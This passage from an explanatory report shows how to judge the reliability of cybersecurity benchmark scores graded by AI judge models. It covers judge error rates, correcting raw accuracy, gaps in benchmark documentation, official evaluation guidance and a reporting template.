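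4. Did experts check the judge? The most useful evidence is the number of right and wrong answers that the judge accepted and rejected. If the publisher gives only an agreement rate, that still sets a limit. With 87% agreement, the judge and the experts differ on 13% of answers, so the true accuracy can't be more than 13 points from the raw one (0.49 to 0.75). This assumes that the agreement rate holds for the whole test. Agreement with another judge model sets no such limit.
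5. What does the error bar cover? The published 0.034 is what the basic formula gives, so the publisher probably treated the 200 questions as independent. If they came in groups of five, 0.051 may be closer. A standard error of about 0.017 would suggest that the publisher ran four epochs and counted the 800 answers as separate questions.
6. Can outsiders re-score the answers? With the stored answers and criteria, a reader can test the judge directly. One expert could grade 50 of the accepted answers in about four hours. In the team's expert-graded sample, 10 of the 67 accepted answers were wrong, so a check of a similar judge should find seven or eight mistakes.

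### Gaps in published documentation

Benchmark documentation often leaves out settings that affect the score. In each of their eight benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings, including the prompt, the length limit, the extraction rule and the denominator. They then compared the documentation with the released software.

Of the 72 combinations, 28 matched. The documentation left 36 undefined and eight were contradictory, for a total of 44 gaps (61%). The MMLU computer security questions had one gap, while RedSage-Bench and SecBench had eight each.

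None of the eight benchmarks documented its stop sequence, the text at which the software cuts off a model's reply. RedSage-Bench's software stops at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reached a line break while it was still reasoning, so it was cut off before answering and scored 0.0%. Without that stop sequence, and with enough tokens to finish reasoning, it scored 85.9%.

Contradictions between a paper and its code can matter just as much. CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but its released program doesn't set one and uses whatever default applies. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% with the defaults and 57.2% with the paper's settings.

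The audit's count covers only documentation, so a reader may find some of the missing settings by studying the software. But the count may also be slightly generous. Berriche and colleagues treat SECURE's extraction and scoring rules as matched, although they note that its developers released neither as software. A judge-graded evaluation has even more to document, including the judge's version, prompt and temperature.

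### Ratings of cybersecurity benchmarks

*MEQA* (Raldua Veuthey, Majid et al., 2025) rated nine cybersecurity question-answering benchmarks on eight criteria, divided into 44 narrower criteria that were each scored from 1 to 5. The benchmarks' averages ranged from 2.7 for SECURE and SecQA to 3.6 for HarmBench-Cyber.

Most benchmarks scored well on reproducibility and comparability but badly on prompt robustness and reliability. Prompt robustness covers testing each model with differently worded prompts. Reliability includes sharing the models' answers, reporting standard errors and measuring agreement between graders, so a benchmark with a low reliability score probably lacks much of what a reader needs to check its results.

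The good marks for reproducibility seem to conflict with the 44 gaps, probably because MEQA gives credit for publishing code, prompts and instructions, whereas the audit checked whether the code and the documentation described the same procedure. SecEval averaged 3.2 and stood out for its evaluation design, yet the audit found gaps in six of its nine settings.

Raldua Veuthey and colleagues also used a model as an evaluator. Three people first scored the benchmarks independently. They gave identical scores on more than 80% of the narrower criteria and never differed by more than one point. GPT-4o then scored each criterion from a written explanation of how well the benchmark met it. Its scores tended to match the human ones, especially at 1 and 5. The paper gives no agreement rate, although one of MEQA's criteria is that benchmark developers should calculate how often a model evaluator agrees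 with experts. GPT-4o gave inflated scores when the text had a positive tone, and occasionally scored criteria that didn't apply.

A benchmark's grades may still be accurate even if the benchmark has a low rating. For example, MEQA marks down right-or-wrong grading and favours a scale from 1 to 10, but judges in *ResearchRubrics* agreed with people more often when they had only two grades.

Audits can contain mistakes too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five kinds, including faulty answer extraction and changes to a test that silently have no effect. The paper applies a six-point check to its own audit of two models on five safety benchmarks, and none of the ten model-benchmark pairs passes.

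### Official guidance

International guidance from July 2026 covers judges directly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a network of nine countries and the European Union, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It recommends that evaluators:

- compare the judge with human graders on a representative sample;
- use the same judge and grading criteria for every model;
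- keep complete logs of both the evaluated model's answers and the judge's grading;
- record the model version, provider, code version and settings;
- report a standard error or an interval.

NAAIMES also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on questions that don't count toward the final score, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A reader should therefore ask whether the publisher adjusted its prompts on the same 200 questions it used for the published score.

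The guidance doesn't specify how large the human-graded sample should be, how well the judge has to perform on it, or how to interpret the results. It does give one good reason to keep questions and answers private, which is that they are then less likely to end up in a model's training data. A publisher with private questions can still release the results of its expert check, or let an independent evaluator see the answers.

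In the US, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidelines, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft's third part covers analysing and reporting results. The NAAIMES document still linked to it in July.

Another NIST publication, AI 800-3, is about error bars. It applies generalized linear mixed models, which can separate several sources of variation, to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this method measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But a program can check the answers in all three benchmarks, so the results don't show how to account for a judge's mistakes.

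The guidance for Inspect Evals suggests that evaluators using a judge to compare systems start with 50 to 100 trusted grades, and collect more if the intervals are too wide to tell the systems apart. The guidance allows those grades to come from a stronger judge model instead of people. If a publisher says that it calibrated its judge, the reader should find out whether the grades came from people or a model.

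### What one recent cybersecurity paper discloses

The audit is itself a recent cybersecurity evaluation that depends on a judge, and Berriche and colleagues answer most of the six questions about it. They name GPT-5.4 as the judge, keep its prompt and temperature fixed, and give its grading dates (21 April to 5 May 2026). They state their rules for unreadable answers and failed grading requests. They also put the models' raw replies and the run logs in a public repository, so other researchers can regrade the replies.

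The evaluators' error bars account for the choice of questions. They state that they didn't measure how much the scores would vary if the models answered again. They also list four choices that another evaluator could reasonably make differently, such as whether to give partial credit for a related threat group, and report how much each can change the scores.

The human check of the judge is the weakest part for anyone interested in free-text answers, because it mostly covered letters, codes and names.

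### A sensitivity check for a published 0.62

When a publisher gives no error rates for its judge, a reader can assume a plausible range and apply the Rogan-Gladen formula at the limits. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are each between 0.85 and 0.98. A raw accuracy of 0.62 then gives:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Calculation | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.47/0.83 | 0.57 |
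| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.60/0.96 | 0.63 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.47/0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.60/0.83 | 0.72 |

The true accuracy could be as low as 0.57 if the judge is lenient and as high as 0.72 if it is strict. That is a 15-point range, even though every judge in the table would grade correctly at least 85% of the time.

These figures leave out the sampling error from the choice of questions. To include it, the reader can apply the formula to the ends of the published 95% interval, 0.553 and 0.687. The lower end with the lenient judge gives 0.49, and the upper end with the strict judge gives 0.80. If the questions came in groups and the standard error is really 0.051, the range widens to 0.45–0.84. None of these ranges is a 95% confidence interval, because the judge's error rates are assumed rather than measured.

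The result depends heavily on the assumed range. The team's own judge had a specificity of 0.75, which is outside that range. If the minimum were 0.75, the lowest true accuracy in the table would fall from 0.57 to 0.51. A reader should assume a wider range if the answers are long, the criteria are vague or the judge had no reference answer. A narrower range is reasonable for short factual answers with precise criteria.

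With the original range, the published score supports a claim that the model answers between half and four fifths of such questions correctly, but not a claim that it passes a threshold of 0.60.

### A claimed lead of four points

Suppose the same report gives a second model a score of 0.66 and says that this model is better than the first. Both models answered the same 200 questions, and the same judge graded their answers.

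The first problem is the small number of questions. The standard error of a paired difference is often close to that of a single score, here 0.034, which gives a 95% interval for the lead of about −0.03 to 0.11. The lead could therefore be due to chance, however good the judge is. With 2,000 independent questions, the interval would be about 0.02 to 0.06, and the judge would become the main concern.

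If the judge has the same error rates on both models' answers, the second model really is ahead. Its true lead is the raw lead divided by J. For the assumed range, J is between 0.70 and 0.96, so the true lead would be between 4.2 and 5.7 points.

But the judge may be more lenient towards the second model. Suppose both models have a true accuracy of 0.64 and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers from each. If it also accepts 3% of the first model's wrong answers and 14% of the second's, the raw scores will be 0.62 and 0.66. These error rates are all within the assumed range. If the judge's error rates can vary across that range independently for each model, the second model's true accuracy could be anywhere from 11 points below the first's to 20 points above it.

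In Fiedler's mathematics test, the raw grades gave Qwen 2.5 a false lead of about this size over Gemma 3, although the two were almost equally accurate. Qwen led by 4.6 points under Mistral Large's grades and by 3.8 under Gemma 4's. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have seen judges from two different companies agree on a statistically significant lead.

Expert grades on a random sample of both models' answers could show whether the judge grades both models by the same standard. Without them, the reader can conclude that the judge accepted more of the second model's answers, but not that more of those answers were right.

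### A reporting template

Fiedler recommends that publishers state whether a score is raw or corrected, and treat comparisons between models separately from single scores. Publishers should describe the expert-graded sample, including whether several models share it, and explain what each interval covers. They should also report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, along with the difference in J between models, and make a weaker claim if these figures are poor.

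The template below, filled in for the running example, combines that checklist with the counts and settings needed to re-score an evaluation. A publisher that can't fill in a row should say so instead of omitting the row.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Share of answers that security experts would mark correct, for questions about threat reports like these 40 |
| Evaluated model | Exact model ID, provider, run date, prompt, length limit, and settings for content filters and retries |
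| Judge | Exact model ID, full prompt, temperature, Inspect release, and any relationship to the evaluated models |
| Criteria | Version number, with the full text or several complete grading examples |
| Counts | 200 answers: 124 correct, 76 incorrect; no refusals, unreadable grades or software failures |
| Raw accuracy | 0.62, standard error 0.051, grouped by report, one epoch |
| Error bar covers | Choice of reports and questions, and random variation in answers and grades; not the judge's leniency |
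| Expert check | Two experts, 100 random answers, 25 from each of four models; the judge accepted 57 of 60 right answers and 10 of 40 wrong ones |
| Judge quality, with 95% intervals | Sensitivity 0.95 (0.86 to 0.98), specificity 0.75 (0.60 to 0.86), J 0.70 (0.55 to 0.85) |
| Corrected accuracy | 0.53 (0.33 to 0.70), Rogan-Gladen, same error rates for all four models |
| Lead of the second model | Raw difference 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09, not grouped by report); too few expert grades to estimate the difference in J |
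| Stored material | Location of the answers, criteria, judge's replies and logs, and who can have access |
| Claim | The judge accepted 62% of the answers. Correcting for its measured errors gives about 53%, with a wide interval. The results don't show which model is better. |
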